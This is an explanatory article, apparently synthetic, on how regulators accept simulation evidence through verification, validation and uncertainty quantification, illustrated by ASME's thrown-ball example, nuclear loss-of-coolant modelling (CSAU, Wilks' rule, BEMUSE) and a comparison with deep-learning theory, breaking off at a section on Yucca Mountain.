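# How regulators accept simulation evidence, and whether theories of deep learning could meet the same tests

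## What it means to verify, validate and quantify the uncertainty of a model

Regulators license reactors, aircraft and medical devices on evidence that they meet safety requirements, and much of that evidence comes from physical tests. Some tests are too expensive to repeat for every variant of a design, some would endanger people, and a few are impossible, such as watching a nuclear waste repository for ten thousand years. In these cases, an applicant may instead submit a computer model's prediction of the test result, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. The checks that inform this decision are called verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ).

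The regulator usually decides with less information than the applicant has. According to Santandrea, Damiano and Anisimov (2025), certification bodies tend to receive a written report and not the model itself. Their paper, *Certification by Analysis*, also describes a study at the Swedish research institute RISE that compared physical tests of steel beams exposed to fire, run across several laboratories, with a parallel round of calculations. The calculated results spread more widely than the measured ones, and in about 13% of cases they gave a less conservative estimate of the beam's performance. Both sets of results complied with every applicable rule, so a certifier could have accepted either. Santandrea et al. object that suppliers of simulations face no equivalent of the accreditation rules that control measurement error in testing laboratories. They do not conclude that tests are inherently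 more trustworthy.

### Checking the mathematics

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a family of standards on VVUQ and teaches the ideas with a thrown ball. The example in ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026) concerns a ball of 0.2 kg and 5 cm radius that leaves a launcher at 50 m/s and an angle of 45°. The question is how far it flies. Two forces act on it, gravity and air drag:

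m dv/dt = −½ C_d ρ A |v| v + m g

Here v is the ball's velocity, ρ the density of the air, A the ball's cross-section, g the downward acceleration of gravity, and C_d the drag coefficient, a measure of how strongly a given shape resists the air. This equation is the mathematical model, and it leaves out wind and spin. No simple formula gives the range with drag, so a program uses Euler's method, which moves the ball forward in small time steps and treats its velocity and the forces on it as constant within each step.

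Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and accurately enough. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) divides it into code verification and solution verification. Code verification checks for mistakes in the program by running it on a problem with a known answer. Without air resistance, for example, the projectile's range is 254.8 m by a formula from school physics. Euler's method overshoots that by about 3.5 m with steps of 0.1 s and by about 1.8 m with steps of 0.05 s. The error halves when the step halves, as it should for this method, so the program passes this test.

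That test covers only gravity, though, because there is no drag in a vacuum. To test the whole equation, programmers can use the method of manufactured solutions. They choose a trajectory, work out what extra force would make it an exact solution, add that force to the program and check whether its output matches the trajectory. Roache (2008), in *Validation*, considers a refinement study against such a solution arguably the most convincing form of code verification.

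Solution verification estimates the numerical error in the answer someone wants to use, when there is no exact answer to compare it with. ASME's example simulates the ball with drag at time steps of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 s, extrapolates from the three smallest steps towards a step of zero, and gets a numerical uncertainty of 2.78 m for the 0.05 s run. If a typing error had halved the drag force, the answers would still have converged smoothly as the steps shrank, but to the wrong range. Roache therefore regards solution verification as meaningless unless code verification comes first. Together, the two checks establish only that the program does its calculations properly, and the equation may still describe the ball poorly.

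### Checking against the world

Validation means measuring how well a model's predictions agree with experiments, for a stated use. In the ball example, ten launches give an average range of 80.26 m, with a standard deviation of 2.01 m, while the model predicts an average of 86.61 m.

Engineers have argued over whether validation includes deciding if a model agrees with experiment closely enough. Roache recommends that the analyst report the level of agreement and leave that decision to a later step, because agreement within 5% may be enough for one purpose and not for another. On another contested point, he insists that "no experimental data means no validation". *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) likewise treats validation as an estimate of the model's error, not as a pass-or-fail exercise. A regulator must eventually pass or fail the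 application, but the threshold comes from the context of use, meaning the model's specific role in answering a specific question.

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters to fit data, and it is easy to mistake for validation. Suppose the analysts raise the drag coefficient until the program's range is exactly 80.26 m. This removes the discrepancy but doesn't show whether the equation is right. The new coefficient may be closer to the ball's true drag, or it may be compensating for spin, a headwind, or the overshoot of Euler's method. A coefficient that compensates for one afternoon's headwind will give misleading predictions at another launch angle or on a calm day. According to Roache, validation begins only when analysts compare the tuned model with data they didn't use to tune it. He allows that a model that matches many points with few adjustable parameters is already somewhat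 convincing, though matching a new data set would be more so.

Modellers can deceive themselves even with fresh data if they have seen them, because people tend to stop looking for faults once the answer looks right. A blind prediction prevents this because the modeller fixes it before seeing the experimental result.

### Where uncertainty comes from

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how wrong a prediction may be and where the error comes from. For the ball, the analysts assign a spread to each uncertain input: 10% for the drag coefficient, 5% for the air density and 1% each for launch speed and angle. They then draw 10,000 random combinations of these inputs and run the program on each. The ball's predicted ranges have a standard deviation of 5.89 m, and the drag coefficient contributes more to it than any other input.

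These inputs are uncertain for different reasons. The launch speed varies naturally from one throw to the next, and further study would not remove this variation, which is called aleatory uncertainty. The drag coefficient is roughly fixed for a given ball, but the analysts do not know it well. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and wind tunnel tests would reduce it. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) describe a disagreement over how to express epistemic uncertainty. On a strict view, lack of knowledge justifies only an interval, with no claim that values in the middle are likelier than those at the ends. In practice, many nuclear analysts use probability distributions for all uncertain inputs, as ASME does with the ball. The choice affects the result because, under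 a probability distribution, an unusually slippery ball rarely coincides with an unusually fast launch, so the extremes count for little. An interval keeps the extreme drag values at full weight.

Error in the form of the model lies in the equation, not in the numbers that go into it. If the real ball spins, the air pushes it sideways or upwards, but all 10,000 runs omit that push. The spread of their results shows how the equation responds to uncertain inputs, and it would look the same if the equation were badly wrong. A decision-maker wants to know more than this spread. The US National Academies describe quantifying the uncertainty of a prediction as making a quantitative statement about the values that the physical system itself may take, often in a setting that nobody has observed. That statement has to include error in the form of the model, and measuring that error requires an experiment.

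### Comparing simulation with data

ASME's standard V&V 20, which ASME (2026) now lists as VVUQ 20, gives a procedure for estimating that error. Hugh Coleman, who chaired the committee behind the standard, traces the approach in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20* to a US Navy research programme of the late 1990s. Engineers in that programme had to judge whether they could rely on flow simulations to design the next generation of ships. The procedure's two basic terms come from experimental measurement. An error is the signed difference between a value and the truth, and an uncertainty is the half-width of an interval that should contain an unknown error.

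Write S for the simulation's result and D for the measured data. The comparison error is

E = S − D

The simulation misses the truth by the sum of three errors: one from the form of the model, one from the inputs and one from the numerical solution. The data miss the truth by a measurement error. Subtract one from the other and the unknown truth cancels:

E = δ_model + (δ_input + δ_num − δ_D)

Only δ_model is of interest, and E is not the same thing, because the errors in the bracket contaminate it. Nobody knows those errors, but the analysts have estimated an uncertainty for each. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, so their uncertainties combine as squares:

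u_val² = u_num² + u_input² + u_D²

The model's own error is then estimated to lie in the interval E ± u_val. The table gives the ball's uncertainty budget, which lists the sources of uncertainty and their sizes and gives a rule for combining them.

| Source | Standard uncertainty | Share of u_val² |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical solution (u_num) | 2.78 m | 16.6% |
| Inputs (u_input) | 5.89 m | 74.7% |
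| Data (u_D) | 2.01 m | 8.7% |
| Combined (u_val) | 6.82 m | 100% |

With E = 86.61 − 80.26 = 6.35 m, the interval for the model's error runs from about −0.5 m to 13.2 m. The equation may be almost perfect, or it may overestimate the distance by 13 m. ASME's slides label the 6.35 m "model bias", but this comparison doesn't establish a bias, because the interval includes zero. The interval extends one standard uncertainty either side of E. For 95% confidence, a worked example in ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) doubles that width, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. Doubling it for the ball gives an interval of roughly −7 m to 20 m.

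A comparison error smaller than u_val does not by itself show that a model is accurate. Suppose the experimenters had measured carelessly, so that u_D was 20 m instead of 2 m. Then u_val would rise to 21 m, and the ratio of E to u_val would fall from 0.93 to 0.30. The agreement would appear to improve, although the model had not changed and the experiment had got worse. The interval would now run from about −15 m to 27 m, which shows how little the comparison constrains the model's error. Even an exact match would be no better evidence under these conditions, because a large error in the model could be cancelled by an equally large error in the data. *Validation methodologies for turbulent variable density flows* (2023), which applies the same kind of ratio to a jet of gas, treats any value of 1 or below as ambiguous because the uncertainty is too large to judge the model's accuracy. A ratio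 far above 1 points to a systematic difference between simulation and experiment.

Reducing the uncertainty in a comparison can therefore make a model look worse. ASME proposes to bring the ball's input uncertainty below 3 m and its numerical uncertainty below 1 m. If both reached those targets and E stayed at 6.35 m, u_val would drop to about 3.7 m and the interval would run from 2.6 m to 10.1 m. The analysts would then have fair grounds to suspect that the equation overpredicts, though not with 95% confidence. The example currently fails ASME's requirement that the prediction hold within 7 m, because the discrepancy plus the combined uncertainty is about 13 m.

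Coleman notes that the sum of squares needs an extra term when the simulation and the data share a source of error, for example when both depend on the same faulty thermometer. Such errors can cancel in E and make the agreement look closer than it is.

### Where the comparison holds

The interval E ± u_val describes the model's error only under the conditions of the experiment. *Overview of ASME V&V 20-2009 standard for verification and validation* (Hills, 2010) states that accuracy under any other conditions is a matter of engineering judgement and outside the standard's scope. Regulators almost always care about other conditions, because an applicant who could test under the conditions of interest would have less need for a model.

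The validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared the model with experiments, and the application domain is the range in which people will rely on it. Suppose the experimenters have launched balls at 20, 25 and 30 m/s. A prediction for 27 m/s is an interpolation, because it falls between tested conditions, while a prediction for 60 m/s is an extrapolation. The drag on a smooth ball of this size falls abruptly somewhere between 30 and 60 m/s, when the thin layer of air along its surface turns turbulent. A model with a constant drag coefficient could therefore match every launch up to 30 m/s and then badly underestimate the range at 60, and the slower launches would not reveal the problem. Interpolation is safer, but it also assumes that nothing abrupt happens between the tested points.

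Santandrea and colleagues describe how RISE, which certifies prefabricated scaffolds for the Swedish market, loads a scaffold section 8 m high until it fails and simulates the same test. If the failure loads and deformations agree within 10%, RISE regards the model as validated. The analysts then extend the model to a height of 24 m and calculate the load it can bear, which determines the rating on the certificate. The argument for this extension is that the taller scaffold consists of the same parts and joints, whose properties RISE has tested separately. That is a reasonable argument from engineering knowledge, but RISE checked the 10% agreement only on the 8 m section.

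Some members of the V&V 20 community are trying to estimate a model's error at conditions that haven't been tested. In *Estimating Modeling Errors at an Application Point Using Regression*, Peltier, Ghia and colleagues take the upper and lower ends of E ± u_val at each tested condition, fit a trend through each set, and extend both trends to the untested condition. They then widen the resulting interval to allow for scatter around the trends and numerical error at the new point. They are developing the method as a supplement to the standard. It still assumes that the trends continue, so in the ball example, extrapolating from the slow launches would have missed the sudden drop in drag.

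### Neural networks, and theories about them

Much the same vocabulary applies to theories of deep learning, once it is clear what plays which part. A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what defines a training run: the network's architecture, a set of data, an objective and a rule for updating the weights. The objective is usually a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. The usual rule is gradient descent. At each step the program computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

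θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training starts from random weights and repeats this update many times. The developers then measure the network's error on test data, which they kept out of training.

Theories of training dynamics are meant to predict how the weights and the loss change during training, for instance how fast the loss falls or at what learning rate training becomes unstable. Theories of generalization are meant to predict how well the trained network will perform on data it was not trained on, and to explain why some networks do much better on such data than others that fit their training data equally well.

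When someone checks such a theory, the "model" in the engineering sense is the theory itself, a set of simplified equations or a formula that yields a number. The "experiment" is a real training run and the measurements researchers take from it. These terms can be confusing because machine-learning practitioners call the network the model. They also call the data they use to choose settings such as the learning rate a "validation set", whereas engineers would call it calibration data. The network does become the model in the engineering sense when engineers train it to imitate a physical system such as a reactor. Wu and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examine this case and find that the sources of uncertainty, including noisy data, gaps in the data and the randomness of training, are usually too entangled to estimate separately, so it is hard to draw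 up an itemised budget like the one for the ball.

The V&V 20 quantities carry over fairly directly to a theory about networks. S is the loss or test error that the theory predicts, and D is the value that researchers measure. The numerical term covers any approximation in solving the theory's equations. The input term covers any properties of the data or starting weights that the theory requires and researchers have to estimate. Measurement should be easy, because, as Simon and colleagues stress, researchers can record every weight and every value of the loss, which few experimental sciences can match. But there is still a data term, because two runs that differ only in their random starting weights give different results, and a test set is only a sample. If a network gets 5% of 10,000 test examples wrong, sampling alone gives that figure a standard uncertainty of about 0.2 percentage points,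 so a prediction within 0.1 points of it does not show that the theory is accurate to 0.1 points.

Both domains also apply to a theory of deep learning. Its validation domain is the set of architectures, data sets, learning rates and network sizes on which researchers have compared it with real training runs. Simon and colleagues want the conditions under which any mature theory applies to be specified, as they are for physical theories, and they expect theirs to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. Researchers who check a theory on small networks and then use it to predict a large one are extrapolating, as RISE does with its scaffolds.

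## Loss of coolant in a nuclear reactor

Nuclear regulators have relied on computer models of loss-of-coolant accidents since the 1970s, because nobody can stage one in a full-size power plant. In a pressurised water reactor, pumps drive water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps the water liquid at more than 300 °C. The uranium fuel sits in long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called the cladding. If one of the large pipes that return water to the core breaks, the pressure collapses within seconds, much of the water flashes to steam, and most of it escapes through the break. Engineers call this phase the blowdown.

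The chain reaction stops almost at once, but the fuel still holds a lot of heat, and radioactive decay keeps producing more. The cladding heats up because it is surrounded by steam instead of water. Pressurised tanks, called accumulators, and emergency pumps then inject cold water. This water refills the bottom of the reactor vessel, then rises through the core until it quenches the rods, a phase called reflood. The cladding temperature usually peaks during blowdown and again during reflood.

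Very hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction releases more heat, produces hydrogen and turns the metal into brittle oxide, so the tubes may shatter when the cold water arrives. In the United States, section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.46) sets five criteria to prevent this, summarised in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988). The cladding must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C, or 1,477 K) at its hottest point. Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of its thickness, and the hydrogen must not exceed 1% of the amount that would form if all the cladding reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for the long term. The rule applies to the plant's "calculated cooling performance" (eCFR, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*),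 so whether a plant complies depends on a model's output.

### From prescribed pessimism to realistic calculation

Appendix K of the rule, which took effect in January 1974, specified how applicants had to do the calculation. They had to make assumptions that would raise the calculated temperature, in the expectation that the real temperature would be lower, but they did not have to estimate their uncertainty. For example, applicants had to assume 1.2 times the decay heat given in the industry standard of the time. If a rod dried out during blowdown, they could not assume that it returned to efficient boiling, even if conditions would have allowed it. Appendix K also prescribed how much emergency water to count as lost through the break before it could reach the core.

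Boyack and colleagues report an early study of how much the conservative assumptions raised the predicted temperatures. Analysts removed five of these assumptions one after another and reran the accident simulation each time. Together, the removals lowered the peak temperature during reflood by about 700 °F (390 K) but barely changed the peak during blowdown.

By the 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regarded this pessimism as a problem. The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (Regulatory Guide 1.157, 1989) explains that the rules restricted how some plants could operate but did not make them safer. The rules also drew engineers at the NRC and in industry into analyses whose assumptions were known to be unphysical. Realistic calculations also give a better basis for operators' instructions during smaller leaks, when the outcome depends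 heavily on what the operators do.

The 1988 revision of 10 CFR 50.46 kept the five criteria but let applicants either continue to use Appendix K or submit a realistic calculation, which the NRC calls a "best estimate". Applicants who chose the realistic method had to quantify its uncertainty and show a "high probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. The 1989 guide accepts 95% as a high probability, mainly for consistency with engineering practice in similar matters. It does not derive the figure from an acceptable level of risk. Under the guide, models should also predict the average of the experimental data, whereas an Appendix K model could simply bound them.

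Plant owners had a financial reason to choose the realistic method. Boyack and colleagues list higher power output, longer fuel cycles and more flexible operation among the possible benefits. Each of these uses up some of the margin between the predicted temperature and the limit, so the method's value to an owner depended on how much margin it could show.

### The CSAU method

The NRC and its contractors developed a procedure for quantifying the uncertainty, called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU). In the first two of its 14 steps, the analysts choose an accident scenario and a plant, because a code may calculate one accident well and another badly. They tried the procedure on one example, a large break in a cold leg, one of the pipes that return cooled water to the vessel, at a four-loop plant designed by Westinghouse.

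Next, experts list the physical processes in the accident and rank them by their effect on the safety criteria in a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT). Only the processes near the top go through the full analysis. The ranking for the example included the flow out of the break, the heat stored in the fuel and the behaviour of the pumps when steam and water pass through them together. It also included two ways emergency water can fail to cool the core. In bypass, steam sweeps the water around the vessel and out of the break. In steam binding, droplets carried out of the core boil in the steam generators, and the resulting pressure holds back the water rising through the core.

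The analysts then freeze the code, so that nobody can alter it during the evaluation, and collect its documentation. They compare what the code can model with what it must model according to the ranking. The code in the example, TRAC-PF1/MOD1, did not model nitrogen dissolved in the emergency water, so the analysts had to allow for that omission separately.

Steps seven to ten compare the code with experiments. The analysts draw up a matrix of separate-effects tests, which isolate one process, such as water running down the outer channel of the vessel, and integral tests, which reproduce a whole accident in a small replica of the plant. They divide the plant into the cells in which the code will solve its equations, and they must use the same division for the tests. Otherwise, good agreement with the tests would be weak evidence that the plant calculation is accurate. They estimate the code's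 typical error and scatter from the comparisons, and check whether the error changes with the size of the facility.

The last four steps add uncertainty about the reactor's state when the pipe breaks, calculate how each uncertain quantity affects the cladding temperature, and combine the results. In the example, the team ran TRAC 184 times with different combinations of seven uncertain parameters. They fitted simple formulas to the results and drew 50,000 random samples from those formulas, because running TRAC that many times would have taken too much computing time. They treated every value in a parameter's range as equally likely, because the literature supported no particular distribution.

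The team also estimated five corrections outside the sampling and added them with their signs. The table gives the resulting budget for the blowdown peak and for the later of the two reflood peaks, in °F.

| Contribution | Blowdown peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile from sampling | 1,447 | 1,336 |
| Hottest channel, left out to save cost | +63 | −14 |
| Dissolved nitrogen, missing from the code | – | +18 |
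| Error in a heat-transfer formula | +47 | +160 |
| Steam binding at full scale | – | +106 |
| Bypass at full scale | – | −34 |
| Total | 1,557 | 1,572 |

The final figure of 1,572 °F (1,129 K) is 628 °F below the limit. Sampling alone made the blowdown peak the hottest, 111 °F above the second reflood peak, but the corrections reversed that order. The largest correction came from a mistake in how TRAC implemented a published heat-transfer formula. Because the code was frozen, the team added the effect of the mistake to the result instead of fixing the program.

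The ranking step depends on the experts, because a process they rank too low is never assigned an uncertainty. Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues (2011), in *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation*, object that ranking tables rest on prior judgement and take a great deal of staff time. They prefer to vary many inputs and use the calculations to find which ones matter. That approach can reveal that the experts ranked a parameter too low, but it can't reveal a process that the code leaves out. In the CSAU example, checking the code against the ranking did reveal a missing process.

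### From a small facility to a full-size plant

Almost all the experiments take place in facilities much smaller than a power plant. The argument for applying their results to the plant is that two systems of different size can obey the same equation once all quantities are expressed as ratios. Take a fuel rod that has dried out. It has heat capacity C and produces power Q, and it loses heat through its surface area A to steam at temperature T_s, with a heat-transfer coefficient h:

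C dT/dt = Q − hA(T − T_s)

Now measure time as a fraction τ of the period t₀ for which the rod stays dry. Measure the rod's temperature above the steam as a multiple θ of its starting value ΔT. The equation becomes

dθ/dτ = Π₁ − Π₂θ, where Π₁ = Q t₀/(C ΔT) and Π₂ = hA t₀/C

Π₁ and Π₂ are dimensionless groups, meaning that their units cancel. Π₁ compares the heat produced during the dry period with the excess heat the rod held at the start, and Π₂ measures how quickly the steam carries heat away. Rods of different sizes follow the same curve if they have the same Π₁ and Π₂, so an experimenter who matches both groups can apply the small rod's curve to the large one.

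A whole reactor has many such groups, covering the flow of water and steam as well as heat, and no small facility can match them all. The mismatch is called scaling distortion. In the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), a small experimental reactor, the rods were only 1.676 m long. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase III Report* (2007) notes that water quenched the whole core in about 65 seconds in one test, whereas a typical plant would take 200 to 450 seconds, and suggests that the short core is part of the reason. If the rods are otherwise alike, both groups are three to seven times smaller in LOFT than in the plant. The test then reproduces the early heating of the rods but ends before the later part of the accident, when the highest temperature occurred in the CSAU example.

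Bypass shows how a distortion can mislead. Water descends the outer channel of the vessel against rising steam, and one group that governs this contest is

ρ_s v² / [(ρ_w − ρ_s) g D]

where v is the speed of the steam, D the width of the vessel, g the acceleration of gravity, and ρ_s and ρ_w the densities of steam and water. To match this group at one-fifth scale, experimenters slow the steam to about 45% of its speed in the plant. But surface tension helps set the size of the water drops, and the drops don't shrink with the vessel. They are therefore too large for the channel, and a second group no longer matches.

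Boyack and colleagues describe a check of TRAC against bypass tests at 1/15, 2/15, 1/5 and full scale. The code predicted that too much emergency water would reach the bottom of the vessel at the small scales, and too little at full scale. Analysts who had only the small tests would have corrected the code in the wrong direction. The full-scale error was on the safe side, which is why the table shows a reduction of 34 °F. Under the 1989 guide, a code that cannot scale up is unacceptable if its predictions err on the unsafe side.

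### The 59-run rule

Fitting CSAU's formulas takes more code runs as the number of uncertain inputs grows, and the original example used fewer than ten inputs. In 1985 the German reactor safety organisation GRS proposed a method that avoids this growth in runs, based on a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks. The analyst draws a random value for every uncertain input, runs the code, and repeats this n times. The highest temperature among the n runs serves as the upper bound.

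To see how many runs this takes, let T₉₅ be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows T₉₅, but each run has a 0.95 chance of falling below it. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n fall below it is 0.95ⁿ. The chance that the hottest run lies above T₉₅ is therefore 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and the analyst wants this to be at least 95%:

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

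The smallest sufficient number of runs is 59. This holds for 10 uncertain inputs or for 60, because the argument does not depend on the number of inputs or the shape of the temperature distribution. One 95% figure is the share of possible runs that the bound should cover, and the other is the confidence that it covers that share.

The highest temperature from 59 runs can vary a lot between sets of runs, and is often well above T₉₅. With 93 runs, the analyst can use the second-highest temperature and keep the same guarantee, and with 124 runs the third-highest. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends 150 to 200 runs, particularly if the bound is close to a legal limit, because the bound then varies less by chance and is less likely to be needlessly high.

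The guarantee covers only the error that comes from seeing a sample of the possible runs. It holds only if the list of inputs, their ranges and their distributions are correct. If the range for decay heat is too narrow, the bound is too low, and more runs won't correct it. The guarantee also doesn't cover error in the form of the model, as was true of the random runs for the thrown ball. Analysts can represent some of this error by multiplying a heat-transfer formula by an uncertain factor, which allows for a process that is stronger or weaker than it is in the code. But such a factor can't represent a process that the code leaves out, and the 59 runs would not reveal the omission because, unlike the comparison error E in V&V 20, they involve no measurement.

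The derivation also assumes that every run finishes. In the exercise described below, 11 of one French team's 59 runs crashed after reflood began, and the team discarded them. For any quantity that depends on the missing part of those runs, only 48 runs remain, so the confidence falls to 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%. Even that figure assumes that the crashes were unrelated to how hot the rods would have become.

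### Ten teams and one experiment

LOFT was the only facility in which experimenters staged whole loss-of-coolant accidents with a nuclear core. It was a 50-megawatt reactor with 1,300 fuel rods, one working cooling loop and a second loop in which operators could simulate a break by opening valves. In test L2-5 they simulated a complete break of a cold leg and disconnected the pumps from their flywheels, so that the flow would stop early and the core would not get wet again too soon. The cladding temperature peaked at 1078 ± 13 K, roughly 400 K below the legal limit, about 28 seconds after the break.

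Between 2004 and 2010, an OECD programme called BEMUSE (Best Estimate Methods – Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation) used this test to compare ways of quantifying uncertainty. Ten teams from seven countries used five codes to calculate uncertainty bands for the test. Each band ran from the estimated 5th percentile to the estimated 95th. Nine teams used Wilks' formula, while the University of Pisa extrapolated from the errors its code had made on earlier experiments.

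| Quantity | Bands containing the measurement | Width of the bands |
|---|---|---|
| First temperature peak | 9 of 10 | 138–471 K |
| Second temperature peak | 9 of 10 | 127–599 K |
| Time when the accumulators start to inject | 6 of 10 | 0.7–5.1 s, and 15.5 s for Pisa |
| Time when the whole core is quenched | 10 of 10 | 10 to more than 78 s |

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls these results quite satisfactory. Eight of the ten teams produced bands that contained all the measured temperatures. Of the other two, a team in Barcelona set its lower bound for the first peak too high, which errs on the safe side. But a Swiss team set its upper bound for the second peak below the measured temperature, which would be dangerous in a licence application. Both teams had some of the narrowest bands.

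The score is weaker evidence for the methods than it seems. The test data had been available for more than 20 years and the teams had already analysed the experiment in an earlier phase, so their predictions were not blind. All ten teams calculated the same experiment, so the nine successes are not independent tests. A band 471 K wide is also very likely to contain the measured value. For two Korean teams with wide temperature bands, one or two extreme runs set the lower bound.

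A regulator would look mainly at the upper bounds, since those are compared with the legal limit. The teams' upper bounds differed by up to 150 K for the first peak and 200 K for the second. The choice of inputs explains much of this. The nine teams that used Wilks' formula each varied 13 to 64 inputs, and more than 150 in total, but only decay heat and the heat transfer through a film of steam on the rods appeared on every list. Teams also read the same documents differently. Most took LOFT's stated uncertainty in power to be two standard deviations, while one Czech team took it to be one standard deviation, which doubled its range. For many inputs the teams relied on expert judgement alone. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that regulators would challenge this and recommends deriving the ranges from experiments wherever data exist.

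### The same exercise for a power plant

BEMUSE then moved to Zion, a closed power plant near Chicago with a thermal power of 3,250 megawatts, 65 times that of LOFT. The fourteen groups in this phase had no measured accident to compare their results with. To reduce the disagreement, the organisers supplied the plant data and a list of common uncertain inputs with agreed ranges.

Even before the teams added uncertainty, their best estimates of the peak temperature ranged from 1,185 K to 1,326 K, leaving margins of between 151 K and 292 K below the 1,477 K limit. The teams' uncertainty bands all overlapped only between 1,221 K and 1,238 K. If the actual peak had been outside that range, at least one team's band would not have included it.

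Glaeser and colleagues attribute the small overlap partly to the spread in best estimates. They add that three groups used only the common list, which left out uncertainty in the codes' own physical models. In *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant* (2011), Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues trace the spread in best estimates to how the teams represented the reactor vessel. Some modelled the flow in three dimensions and others in one, which changed how much emergency water bypassed the core. The teams also differed in how closely they followed the organisers' recommendations. Zion had closed in 1998, so nobody could supply missing details of the plant.

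Glaeser and colleagues nonetheless consider the methods mature enough for licensing, provided that users are skilled and experienced with both the code and the uncertainty method. The spread among teams is easier to accept when the margin is large. In the CSAU example the margin was 349 K, more than the largest difference between upper bounds in the LOFT exercise. This comparison is rough, because the margin is a result for one plant and code, while the LOFT teams disagreed about a small test reactor. If an owner used up most of such a margin by raising the plant's power, whether the plant complied could depend on which team did the analysis.

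### Regulatory Guide 1.203 and the rule changes of 2025 and 2026

In December 2005 the NRC extended this approach to other reactor accidents and disturbances. Regulatory Guide 1.203 sets out practices for engineers who develop and assess analysis methods, according to the NRC's notice of issue, *Regulatory Guide* (2006). Methods the agency had already approved remained acceptable. A companion document for NRC reviewers, *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), describes what an applicant has to show.

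Much of it turns the CSAU steps into general requirements. Applicants identify the accident and rank its phenomena, then test a frozen version of their method with the same settings they will use for the plant. They need separate-effects tests to find the uncertainty of individual models and integral tests to check how the processes interact. The assessment must cover the whole range of conditions in the accident. Applicants must also identify the important dimensionless groups through a scaling analysis and evaluate how any distortions affect the comparison with experiments.

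Applicants must also compare the code's predictions with measurements of all the important variables, not just the cladding temperature. A code could overestimate both the heat produced and the cooling and still get the right temperature. Someone would find the error only by checking the water flow as well. The combined uncertainty must be smaller than the margin in the design. The documentation must be clear enough for a qualified engineer to understand without asking its author.

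A petitioner asked the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that rupture, 1% in a small break and 10% in a large one. The petitioner argued that German reactors already have to meet a rupture limit, according to the federal notice as copied by FR Tracker. The NRC denied the petition in July 2025, as PRIA's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025) reports.

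Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. In March 2026 the agency approved Part 53, a voluntary licensing route for new reactors. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that Part 53 gives a central role to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are and how severe they would be. Applicants on this route propose their own overall measures of risk.

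In October 2026 the NRC completed a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse test data and analyses from demonstration reactors built by the energy and defence departments. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* notes that applicants must still identify how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration, which raises the same questions as scaling up from LOFT. Opponents feared that the rule would weaken independent oversight. The NRC replied that it would review each application independently and that the underlying requirements had not changed, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

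A broader NRC proposal from July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would revise 10 CFR 50.59, which determines what a plant's owner may change without the NRC's prior approval. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* reports that owners could make some changes to their analysis methods without the NRC review now required, if they first adopted an acceptable programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency's chairman presents the proposal's 17 measures as optional routes. He expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

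The NRC would then judge an owner's programme in advance and leave individual changes of method to the owner. The BEMUSE results are a reason for caution. Teams using the same uncertainty method disagreed mainly over detailed choices about inputs and modelling, which a reviewer would find by examining the calculation.

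## The Yucca Mountain waste repository

Yucca Mountain is a ridge in the Nevada desert, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, where the US government planned to bury 70,000 tonnes of nuclear waste, mostly spent fuel from power plants. Some of that waste stays radioactive for millions of years. To get a licence, the Department of Energy (DOE) had to predict the radiation dose to people living nearby for the next 10,000 years, a period later extended to a million years. Reactor engineers could compare their codes with a small-scale accident at LOFT, but any test of DOE's prediction would take as long as the period it covers.

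The federal appeals court ruling in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2004) describes the repository's design. Tunnels would run through the rock 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table. The waste would lie in metal cylinders, called waste packages, under metal shields that keep off dripping water. The packages and shields are engineered barriers, and the rock is a natural barrier that should limit the water reaching the packages and slow any radioactive material that escapes.

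### From rainwater to a radiation dose

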